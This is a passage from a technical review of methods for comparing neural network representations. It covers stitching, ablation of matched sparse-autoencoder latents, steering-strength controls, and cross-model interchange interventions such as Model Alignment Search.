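They then replaced the sender with random numbers. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to each to make 6,000 examples per class. These examples also stitched successfully into a shape-trained receiver. Accuracy fell when they increased the noise, which made the clusters overlap more. This supports their explanation that a sender needs well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent.

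In another experiment, Smith and colleagues changed the labels instead of the sender. They cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together with every label moved up by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers. The map had connected the sender's activations for one digit to the receiver's response to another.

Results with larger networks were more mixed. The table gives accuracy at four of the six stitching points. "Shape-trained" networks were trained on a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer reveals the class.

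| Sender and receiver | First point | Third | Fifth | Last | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet into shape-trained | 58% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Shape-trained into ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 45% | 49% | 76% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15% | 25% | 76% | 88% | 78% |

The birdsong receiver had learned to identify ten bird species from images of their recorded songs, and its hybrid assigned each of ten kinds of photograph to one of the species. The hybrid was more accurate than the receiver itself only at the last stitching point, where the receiver contributes just its final linear classifier. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the hybrid amounts to a linear probe of the sender, and its success is almost no evidence about the receiver. The result for clustered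 noise at the third point is more informative, because several of the receiver's nonlinear blocks still had to process the activations.

These experiments show that networks trained from different seeds could have different features and still produce near-zero penalties like those Bansal and colleagues found, but they do not show that the features actually differ.

### Fitting the map to activations

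The most direct repair is to stop training the map on the task. In direct matching, the researcher chooses the map that minimises

Σₓ ‖s(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖²

where B_early(x) is the receiver's normal activation for the same input. This is ordinary linear regression and uses no labels. The receiver's late layers come in only afterwards, to measure how well the hybrid performs.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared this method with training on the task. They used ten ResNets and ten vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test, which looks for the corresponding layer in another network, and checked whether each layer was most similar to itself within its own network.

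| Measure | ResNet, same network | ResNet, other seed | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Error of the direct match | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8% | 8% |

Task-trained stitching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. This may be partly because several layers can give hybrids with nearly the receiver's full accuracy, so tiny differences decide which ranks first. Direct matching did much better on ResNets, but between different transformers, judging similarity by the accuracy of its hybrids was barely better than guessing.

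Balogh and Jelasity also tested the hacking hypothesis by training a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from its activations on unrelated images. The detectors often separated the output of task-trained maps from normal activations perfectly, even when the hybrid was highly accurate. Even some maps that joined a layer to itself, and initially left its activations unchanged, drifted away from normal activations during training. When direct matching gave an accurate hybrid, the activations looked normal. These results are much stronger evidence for hacking than Hernandez and colleagues had.

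Direct matching can be too strict, however. Csiszárik and colleagues found that hybrids built this way failed at several layers where task-trained maps reached nearly full accuracy. One reason may be that regression shrinks uncertain predictions. If the sender explains 25% of the variance in one of the receiver's units, the predicted unit has only half the standard deviation of the real one and may rarely be large enough to affect the next layer.

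Stitching can also be too lenient. In late layers, the activations of both networks often form one cluster per class. A map from one set of cluster centres to the other then fits the activations well, even if the two networks recognise the classes by different cues.

### Inputs the sender cannot tell apart

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) presents a method meant to address this weakness by using both what each network detects and what it is invariant to.

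1. Take a training image and record the sender's activations at the stitching layer.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations are almost the same as for the original image.
3. Show this generated image to the receiver and record its response.
4. Train the map to reproduce that response from the sender's activations.
5. Test the hybrid on ordinary images, and measure how closely its output probabilities agree with the receiver's.

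Suppose the sender detects only colour and the receiver only shape. For a 7 on a red background, the generated image will be red but need not contain a 7, so the receiver will not respond as it does to a 7. The map learns to turn "red" into this uninformative response, and the hybrid fails on ordinary images. If both networks detect shape, the generated image should keep enough of the 7 for the receiver to recognise it. The training target must be the receiver's own response. If the map were trained on the true labels instead, using generated images would make almost no difference, because the sender's activations are nearly the same for the original and generated images.

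In the main test, the sender was trained on photographs with added pixels whose colour revealed the class, and the receiver on ordinary photographs. Standard stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers, even with direct matching. With the generated images, agreement soon fell to chance. It fell less for networks that differed only in their random seeds.

The new method may exaggerate some differences. The generated images start as noise and can look unlike any photograph, so two networks could respond differently to them even if they respond the same way to every ordinary image. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the highest agreement between networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs, and other researchers have found that ordinary networks each ignore different things. A version of the method also failed when one large vision transformer was both sender and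 receiver. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking any of these scores, and they tested only image classifiers.

### Stitching in both directions

A sender may contain everything the receiver needs and more. To detect such cases, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* recommends stitching in both directions and reporting the lower relative accuracy. If stitching A into B gives a relative accuracy of 0.98, but stitching B into A gives only 0.60, the score is 0.60.

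The paper uses two neighbouring layers of one network to show why this is needed. The earlier layer can always replace the later one if the map is allowed to copy the computation between them. The reverse fails if that computation discards information the task needs. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, the two directions often gave similar results, but for many pairs the results differed widely.

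Success in both directions shows that each layer has the information about the labels that the other network needs, but the two networks may have obtained it from different cues. When Smith and colleagues exchanged the roles of their networks, stitching the shape-trained network into the colour-trained one also beat the colour-trained network's own accuracy at some layers. Each network would then count as better than the other, which undermines the idea that a gain in accuracy identifies the better representation. Even a network stitched to itself became more accurate, so the map was adding some processing.

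The choice of task also affects the similarity score. The same paper scored layers on CIFAR-100, first with its 100 classes and then with the 20 broader groups that contain them. Similarity was almost always at least as high for the broad groups, because a layer that can't distinguish two kinds of fish can still recognise both as fish. Stitching is therefore a harder test on a task with many distinct answers.

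### Controls

An untrained sender shows how much the map and the receiver can achieve without the sender's learned features. Suppose the receiver scores 95% and the hybrid 93%. If the hybrid still scores 90% with an untrained sender, the 93% is weak evidence of similarity, but if it scores 30%, the sender's training clearly contributed. Bansal and colleagues found high penalties for untrained senders, especially at later layers. Hernandez and colleagues found low accuracy too, except at some early layers, where a map can easily undo a few random operations. An untrained sender would probably have passed Smith and colleagues' colour tests, since the background colour is easy to read from the pixels, and this would have been a sign that the task was too easy. This control cannot reveal whether the trained sender has learned a different cue, because an untrained network lacks that cue too.

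Limiting the map's capacity reduces what it can learn for itself. Retraining the receiver as well has the opposite effect, and Bansal and colleagues found that full retraining could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. A researcher can restrict the map to rotations, or to low-rank matrices, which pass on only a few directions. But a low rank does not prevent the cluster problem. Ten cluster centres span at most ten dimensions, so a map of rank 10 can send them anywhere. For a task with two answers, such as harmful and harmless, rank 1 and an added constant are enough. Even a rotation can match the clusters if the centres in each layer are equally far from the origin and from each other.

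Csiszárik and colleagues compared stitching maps of rank 4, 8 and 16 and found that maps trained on the task did better than maps fitted to activations. At such low ranks, a map fitted to activations keeps the directions that explain the most variance, but the receiving network may depend on others.

Changing the inputs can reveal which cue the hybrid uses. If colour and digit always agree when the map is trained, the researcher can test the hybrid on digits with random colours. A shape-trained receiver would still classify them correctly, whereas a hybrid that relied only on colour would be right about 10% of the time. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran a similar test with a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes and a receiver trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the map on photographs with added pixels that revealed the class, a cue absent from both networks' training data. They then swapped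 the pixel patterns between classes in the test images. Agreement with the receiver dropped under all the standard ways of training the map, so the map itself had learned to use the pixels. With the generated images, this reliance almost disappeared.

### Interpreting success and failure

When the map is trained on the task and the hybrid matches the receiver's accuracy, the sender's layer separates the classes well enough, on inputs like those tested, that the receiver can use its activations after a simple mapping. When the map is instead trained to reproduce the receiver's normal activations, an accurate hybrid supports the stronger claim that the sender's activations predict those activations closely enough to preserve the receiver's performance. Neither result identifies a shared feature, because the map can mix all the units in the layer.

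A failed stitch also has several possible explanations. The sender may lack the information, or encode it in a form that a linear map cannot extract. The sender may also be worse at the task to begin with, which Smith and colleagues suggest is why their shape-trained sender failed in the ImageNet receiver. Or training may have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues trained maps from 50 random starting points and 50 based on direct matching, and some of the random ones got stuck at low accuracy, so they treat a hybrid's accuracy as a lower bound on what is possible. Smith and colleagues trained their larger hybrids for only 20 passes through the data with a single learning rate, and they suspect that clustered noise might work at earlier layers with more training.

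Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-trained stitching useful as evidence that two layers are not similar when it fails, because the map could have succeeded by hacking the receiver even if the layers differed. This argument is convincing only if the researcher searched thoroughly for a map. One check is to use a copy of the receiver as the sender, with the units of the stitching layer reordered. A perfect map then exists, so if the hybrid fails, the problem is how the researcher trained the map.

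## Ablating matched features and comparing the effects

Stitching compares whole layers, so it cannot show whether two matched units do the same job in their respective networks. A more direct test is to remove each unit from its network and compare how the outputs change. Many matches with high cosine similarity fail this test, and removing units introduces its own errors.

### Why responding alike is not acting alike

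A correlation between two units' activations cannot show whether the units have the same effect on later layers, because each unit's outgoing weights determine that effect.

Suppose three small networks choose between "is" and "are". Each has two units, u₁ and u₂, which both have an activation of 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. A network chooses "are" when its score is positive and "is" when its score is negative.

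| Network | Score | Score for a plural subject | Same score with u₁ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2u₁ − 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2u₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | u₁ + u₂ − 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every unit has a correlation of 1 with every other, and the three networks give the same score to every sentence. But removing u₁ makes A choose the wrong word, has no effect on B and leaves C undecided. In B, u₂ does the job of A's u₁, and correlation would not reveal this with any amount of additional text.

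Researchers usually match the latents of two SAEs by their decoder directions, which determine what a latent adds to the layer but not when it fires, so two matched latents may fire on different inputs.

### Removing a latent and its match

In November 2026, Li tested how often matched latents have the same effect. The experiments used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector (a token) for each patch of the image. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer and sampled 128 latents from each. Pairing every sampled latent one-to-one with a latent in each of the other four SAEs gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The test of a pair has four steps:

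1. Run the encoder on an image and record its output.
2. Subtract the first latent's contribution, which is its activation times its decoder direction, from every token at the chosen layer. Run the later layers and record the change in the output, δ.
3. Do the same with the matched latent, using the second SAE's own activations, and record the change δ′.
4. Repeat this for 500 images that did not train the SAEs, and calculate the output error

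ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the first effect. If removing the match had no effect, ε would be 1. If the two effects are equally large, their cosine similarity must be at least 0.875 for the pair to pass.

The test is not symmetric. If a match has the same effect as the first feature but at half the size, the error is exactly 0.25 and the match just passes. With the roles reversed, the match's effect is twice as large as the first feature's, so the error is 1 and the match fails.

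| Layer and number of latents | Pass at ε ≤ 0.1 | Pass at ε ≤ 0.25 | Pass at ε ≤ 0.5 | Strong matches that pass at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 7.5% | 12% | 16% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 34% | 41% | 46% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 61% | 70% | 75% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

The bound matters most at DINOv2 layer 6, where the share more than doubles between 0.1 and 0.5. The three settings rank in the same order at every bound. Layer 6 may do worst for a reason unrelated to its depth, since its SAEs averaged 552 active latents per token, compared with 223 for SigLIP and 76 for DINOv2 layer 11.

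A match counts as strong if its decoder and encoder cosines both exceed 0.7, a rule similar to the one Paulo and Belrose used to count shared latents. No weaker match passed the ablation test in any of the three settings, but 208 of the 512 strong matches at DINOv2 layer 6 also failed. Counting strong matches at that layer would suggest that 20% of latents recur, although only 12% have a match that reproduces their effect.

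Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. When it was trained on random noise with the same covariance as the real tokens, one of 5,120 pairs passed. Li also kept the trained SAEs but reassigned the matches among the latents, and none of 4,608 pairs passed.

To isolate the role of firing, Li copied each SAE, kept every decoder direction in place and swapped the encoder weights among the latents. Each latent and its counterpart in the copy then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 but fired at different times, and none of these pairs passed.

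Feature splitting explains few of the failures. If the second SAE had split one of the first SAE's latents into several, a combination of those should reproduce the original latent's effect. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to each original latent's contribution, and the number of passes at DINOv2 layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345. Only two of the 2,048 weaker matches there went from failing to passing.

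The passes are concentrated in certain latents. The share of sampled latents that passed with their matches in all four other SAEs was 8% at DINOv2 layer 6, 33% for SigLIP and 58% at DINOv2 layer 11. If each match had passed independently, these shares would have been about 0.02%, 3% and 24%. It is unknown whether such latents also keep their meaning from seed to seed. Li tried to name latents after the objects they responded to, but more than 90% of them did not respond mainly to any labelled kind of object.

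### Why similar directions are not enough

The two contributions can also be compared at the layer itself, before the rest of the encoder processes the change. Let z and z′ be the two latents' activations over all the tokens, and d and d′ their decoder directions, which have length one. The squared difference between the contributions adds up to

Σ ‖z′d′ − zd‖² = Σ z² + Σ z′² − 2 (d · d′) Σ zz′

Dividing by Σ z² gives what Li calls the layer error:

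1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the activations, and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, ‖z′‖/‖z‖. For two latents that are equally active overall (r = 1), the formula gives:

| Decoder cosine c | Activation cosine ρ | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | No |
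| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | No |

In the second row, the decoder directions are nearly identical, but the latents' activations differ too much. With a decoder cosine of 0.95, the activation cosine would have to be at least 0.92.

A difference in overall activity cannot compensate for the mismatch in such a pair. For given c and ρ, the layer error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², so it can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the layer error is at least 0.51 even if the two latents fire in exactly the same pattern. This helps explain why so many matches above the usual cut-off of 0.7 failed at the output.

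### Predicting the result cheaply

Running the later layers for every pair is slow. At DINOv2 layer 6, the full test took about 1.08 seconds per pair, while calculating the layer error took 0.01 seconds. Li therefore checked how well two faster rules predicted the test's outcome. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

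| Setting | Wrong predictions out of 2,560, cosine rule | Wrong predictions out of 2,560, layer rule |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6 | 57 | 34 |
| SigLIP layer 11 | 66 | 23 |
| DINOv2 layer 11 | 86 | 34 |

Both rules did better than predicting that every pair fails, which would have been wrong 304 times at DINOv2 layer 6. The cosine rule was mostly too cautious there, rejecting 53 of the 304 pairs that passed and accepting only 4 that failed. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, which could have biased the comparison in its favour, but the layer rule also made fewer mistakes than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of latents.

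The layer rule can still miss a real difference. One pair at DINOv2 layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a third set of images, with similar results on the earlier sets. The later layers had amplified a small difference. Missing a difference is worse than rejecting a good match, because a researcher would go on to treat two features as matched when their effects differ. Running the full test only where the two rules disagree would have required 37 to 68 tests per setting, and 13 to 27 of the remaining predictions would still have been wrong.

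### Comparing effects in two networks

Both SAEs in each of Li's pairs take activations from the same encoder, so the same later layers processed both ablations. The pass rates therefore measure how reproducible SAE latents are, not how similar two networks are. They suggest an upper limit on the pass rates a comparison between networks could reach.

With two different encoders, even the formula for ε would be meaningless, because their output vectors have no common coordinate system and subtracting one change from the other gives an arbitrary result. A researcher has to compare the effects in an output that both networks share. Two language models with the same vocabulary both assign a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher can record how each ablation changes the log probabilities on the same text and put the two sets of changes into the formula. Weighting each token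 by its probability would keep thousands of very unlikely tokens from dominating the result. For image classifiers, the shared output could be the class probabilities.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* used five GPT-2 models that share a vocabulary, which made them suitable for such a test, but it tested something else. At the last checkpoint in the study, about 5.7% of neurons were universal. The researchers set all the universal neurons in a model to zero at once and measured the increase in its prediction error. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Both measures rose considerably, most of all for universal neurons in the first layer. Removing all the other neurons had little effect.

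That last result is surprising because it would mean GPT-2 can do without about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it. The comparison also did not control for how active the two groups of neurons were. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues used stricter controls in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). On a task that required Gemma 2 2B to look up a label in its prompt, removing nine SAE latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 94% on average.

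Even with better controls, the GPT-2 experiment would show that universal neurons are important, not that matched neurons act alike. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. Removing a neuron from one model could make "is" more likely, and removing its partner from another could make "are" more likely, with the same KL divergence in both. To test for a causal match, the researchers would have had to remove each neuron from its own model and compare the changes in the models' predictions token by token.

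Researchers should also compare the effects input by input, because one latent can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed each latent from Gemma in many contexts and recorded the change in the logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction at the layer itself, but of 10,632 latents that were associated with the country a city is in and had enough data, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. Averaging over contexts could cancel most of an effect that varies this way, so two latents with similar averages might still act differently on every input. Li's formula avoids this by comparing the two effects on each image and then adding up the results.

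### Backups that hide an effect

Removing an important component sometimes changes the output very little because later components make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that self-repair can make ablation underestimate a component's importance.

In a well-known example, GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another, supply the name. If researchers remove these heads, backup heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their effects grew, raised this to 94%.

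Backups can make two equivalent features look different. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the score of the correct word in both networks, but one network has a backup that restores 8 when the feature is removed. Ablation then lowers the score by 10 in one network and by 2 in the other. The output error is 0.64 if the larger effect comes first and 16 if the smaller one does, so the pair fails in either order.

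Backups can also produce a false match. If both networks compensate completely, neither ablation has much effect, and a researcher who looks only at the absolute difference will conclude that the features act alike. Dividing the difference by the size of the first effect prevents this unless that effect is mostly noise. For a similar reason, Li excluded latents whose removal had almost no effect.

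According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a later neuron may already oppose a component in the intact network. Ablating the component can then look as if it triggered a repair. For example, a component might add 10 to a word's score while a later neuron reacts to it by subtracting 4. Removing the component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 6, and the network appears to have repaired the other 4. Recording the later neuron before the ablation can distinguish this existing opposition from a backup that becomes active only afterwards.

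SAE latents have a similar problem when several of them carry the same information. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied latents linked to the characters a chat model plays. In a preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had tied to it. They suggest that other latents carried the same information, or that the model recovered it from other tokens. Removing whole groups of latents can reduce this problem, but it doesn't test individual matches.

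### Choosing what to put in a unit's place

An ablation can set a unit to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. These replacements can change the network by very different amounts, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats them as different doses of one intervention.

The choice of ablation value matters especially for neurons matched by correlation, because correlation ignores any constant added to the activations. If one neuron is always 0 or 1 and its match in another network is always 10 higher on the same input, their correlation is 1. Setting both to zero changes the first by at most 1 but the second by at least 10, and it puts the second network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Any difference in the outputs could come from this unequal treatment. Setting each neuron to its own average changes both by the same amount. The choice matters less for SAE latents,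 because most are already zero on most inputs.

SAEs add another complication because they reconstruct a layer's activations imperfectly. If a researcher replaces the original activations with a reconstruction that lacks one latent, the output changes partly because of the reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by comparing reconstructions with and without the latent. Li subtracted the latent's contribution from the original activations, which keeps the part of them that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

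### The strength of steering

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to a layer instead of removing the feature. It can reveal an effect even when several latents carry the same information, which is why Danilov and colleagues chose it. But ablation tests whether the network relies on a feature, while steering tests whether more of the feature can change the output, so two units may match on one test and differ on the other.

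Steering strongly along almost any direction also changes the output. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice a latent's highest recorded activation at every token, which takes the model well outside its normal range. They kept latents that had a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 generated texts, in at least two of six groups. Random directions scaled in the same way passed this test 72%, 60% and 40% of the time at the three layers. Most real latents had the same effect across different kinds of prompt, but most random directions did not. A researcher who checks only whether steering two matched features changes the output of both networks would therefore find many false matches. The effects have to be similar in content, and more similar than those of random directions steered at the same strength.

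Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that the way researchers equalise the strength of two interventions can also change the result of comparing them. They took pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects and transferred the difference in a group of latents from one sentence to the other. A transfer succeeded if the model then ranked the first sentence's verb above the second's, such as "are" above "is". They did this once with the SAE's own activations for the latents, and once with a second set of activations that reconstructed the layer at least as well.

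On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, intervening with the SAE's own activations produced 175 transfers. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the second intervention so that its vectors had the same total length as the first, it missed 11 of these transfers and produced one on another input. When they scaled it to change the output probabilities by the same KL divergence, the two interventions agreed on every decision. Neither scaling method was always best. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", the interventions agreed most when their lengths were equalised separately at each token.

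Matching the lengths of the vectors added to two networks does little to make the interventions comparable, because the networks can scale their activations differently. The strengths can instead be set to give equal KL divergence, but this matches the interventions by their effect on the output and so builds some agreement into the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat this as a diagnostic for the disagreement that remains. The direction of the change in probabilities can still be compared, because KL divergence fixes only the size of the change. Li used ablation because it has no strength to adjust.

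### Sign errors and latents that never fire

Many matching procedures ignore the sign of a cosine or correlation, so a direction and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. Steering both with the same sign then has opposite effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a case in which this error hid an effect. The steering code pushed a feature the wrong way, and a ReLU at the output clipped the negative result, so the measured effect was exactly 0. With the correct sign, the effect was positive.

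Fixing the error revealed a different kind of mismatch in SAEs that Bal had trained on a small artificial model with known features. Some of these features lay in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE learned one latent for each such line. One latent fired on every input that contained feature 1 and never on inputs that contained only feature 8, its opposite, although its cosine with feature 8 was −0.9997. Removing the latent had no effect on feature 8, but steering it in the negative direction raised feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

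In the better of two SAEs, all 22 well-represented features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.9, but two of these matches never fired when the feature was present. In the worse SAE, 3 of 18 such matches never did. Bal's abstract gives 77%, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts the best match for every feature, including the many matches below 0.9.

A researcher can easily detect the problem by counting how often the latent fires when the feature is present. Bal also tried this on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, using a lower cut-off of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match above the cut-off, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real language models.

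## Swapping activity between networks through a learned map

Removing a feature from two networks shows whether each depends on it. A more demanding test is to replace the feature's value in one network with its value from the other, and check whether the receiving network behaves as the new value implies. Separately trained networks use different coordinates, so the researcher must first train a map from one to the other. As with stitching, a flexible map can produce the expected behaviour even when the networks have little in common.

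### Interchange interventions within one network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as setting part of a system to the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose a network reads some tokens followed by a trigger, and must respond with the same number of tokens. The researcher runs it on a target sequence with five tokens and a source sequence with two, then replaces the activity thought to store the count in the target run with the corresponding activity from the source run. If that activity does store the count, the network should now respond with two tokens. The share of swaps that produce the expected behaviour is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

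The count may not have a unit of its own. Suppose one unit holds c + e and another holds c − e, where c is the count and e is some other property. With c = 5 and e = 1, the target state is (6, 4). With c = 2 and e = −1, the source state is (1, 3). Copying only the first unit from source to target gives (1, 4), which has a count of 2.5 and changes e from 1 to −1.5. Rotating the states by 45 degrees puts c and e on separate axes. Replacing the target's value on the c axis with the source's and rotating back gives (3, 1), which has the source's count of 2 and the target's e of 1.

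*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such a rotation by gradient descent. DAS freezes the network's weights and adjusts the rotation until swaps along the chosen axes produce the expected outputs.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended DAS to swaps between two networks, A and B:

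1. Freeze both networks and give each its own matrix, Qₐ or Qᵦ, which rotates its hidden state and rescales it as a whole.
2. Run A on a source input and B on a target input, and multiply each hidden state by its network's matrix.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of B's rotated state with those of A's. These coordinates form the shared subspace.
4. Undo B's rotation, let B continue from the new state, and compare its output with the behaviour the swap should produce.
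5. Train both matrices to reduce the error, averaged over swaps from A to B, from B to A, within A and within B.
6. Measure accuracy on new swaps and report the worst direction.

For a swap from A to B, B's new state is

h′ = Qᵦ⁻¹ [ (I − D) Qᵦ h(target) + D Qₐ h(source) ]

where I is the identity matrix and D has k ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The swaps within each network make the map less likely to rely on information that is present in a network but doesn't affect its behaviour. If A's shared coordinates contained only such information, a swap from A to B might still succeed, but a swap within A would not change A's behaviour. Each network also needs only one matrix, so comparing ten networks takes 10 matrices, whereas stitching takes 90 maps, one for each direction between each pair.

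### Experiments on counting and toxicity

Grant's main task was the counting task described above, with one to 20 tokens. Some networks were 128-unit gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. Others were two-layer transformers. All were more than 99.99% accurate.

Swaps between GRUs trained from different seeds worked well. The hidden states of a GRU and a transformer looked similar by CKA and RSA, but swaps between them had low accuracy. Earlier research had found that these transformers recompute the count from the preceding tokens at every step, so changing one hidden state has little effect on later steps. A GRU has no access to earlier tokens and must rely on its hidden state. The low accuracy therefore shows only that the transformer does not carry the count forward in its hidden state, which may still contain the count.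 Grant also developed a version that swaps every position up to a chosen point, which suits transformers like these better, and used it to compare their embeddings.

Another experiment compared the method with stitching. For two GRUs, a shared subspace of four dimensions was enough to transfer the behaviour, while a stitching map of rank 2 was already almost perfect. Stitching overwrites the receiver's whole state, so the map only needs to produce one suitable state for each behaviour. Two numbers could be enough for that, such as the count and whether the trigger has appeared. A four-dimensional swap leaves the receiver's other 124 dimensions unchanged. If these still influence the count, the old and new values will conflict and the swap may fail.

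Grant then compared GRUs trained on different number tasks. In one task, the correct number of responses was the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and in another it was the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Using DAS, Grant found a number variable in the networks for each task, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less accurate. The networks seem to encode numbers differently depending on the task.

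In a comparison with GRUs trained on arithmetic, counts transferred well to and from a variable for the number of operations remaining, which ran from 1 to 10, but less well to and from the running total, which went up to 20. Restricting the totals to 1–10 raised the accuracy considerably, though it remained below that for the remaining operations, so some of the apparent difference in encoding came from the larger numbers.

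In the experiment closest to a safety application, Grant fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, to produce either toxic or nontoxic text. After a swap, the receiving model should continue with the tokens the source model had generated. Toxic models had higher swap accuracy with each other than with nontoxic ones, but nontoxic models did not have significantly higher accuracy with each other than with toxic ones. An auditor could therefore learn something about an unknown model by comparing it with a known toxic model, but little by comparing it with a known nontoxic one.

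The models are small, and Grant trained only two seeds for each number task and three for each kind of language model. The error bars come from pairs of seeds, but the nine pairs that match a toxic model with a nontoxic one come from only six models, three of each kind. Treating those pairs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

The main objection to learned swaps is that the map may perform the computation instead of the network. Philosophers have long debated a similar problem. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, early theories held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping connects its states to those of the computation. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this criterion was too easy to meet.

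Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for neural networks. If the map can be any invertible function, interchange interventions can align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
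- Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input has its own hidden state, a complex enough map can identify the input from that state, calculate the algorithm's variables itself and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map only has to produce a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm would give, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for untrained transformers with exact real-number weights. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, but argue that language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

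The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map, so they also tested whether it does. One task was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors match in both pairs or differ in both. With a flexible nonlinear map, an untrained network reached more than 80% swap accuracy, whereas failed alignments scored around 50%. Another task was to complete sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a drink to Mary. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver was the first or second person named, and swapping its value should change the answer. A nonlinear map gave nearly perfect accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These untrained models cannot do the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

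### Restricting the map to linear functions

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS and Model Alignment Search, to which the theorem doesn't apply. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. Their accuracy rose roughly in line with the largest model's ability, so swap accuracy seemed to reflect what the model had learned.

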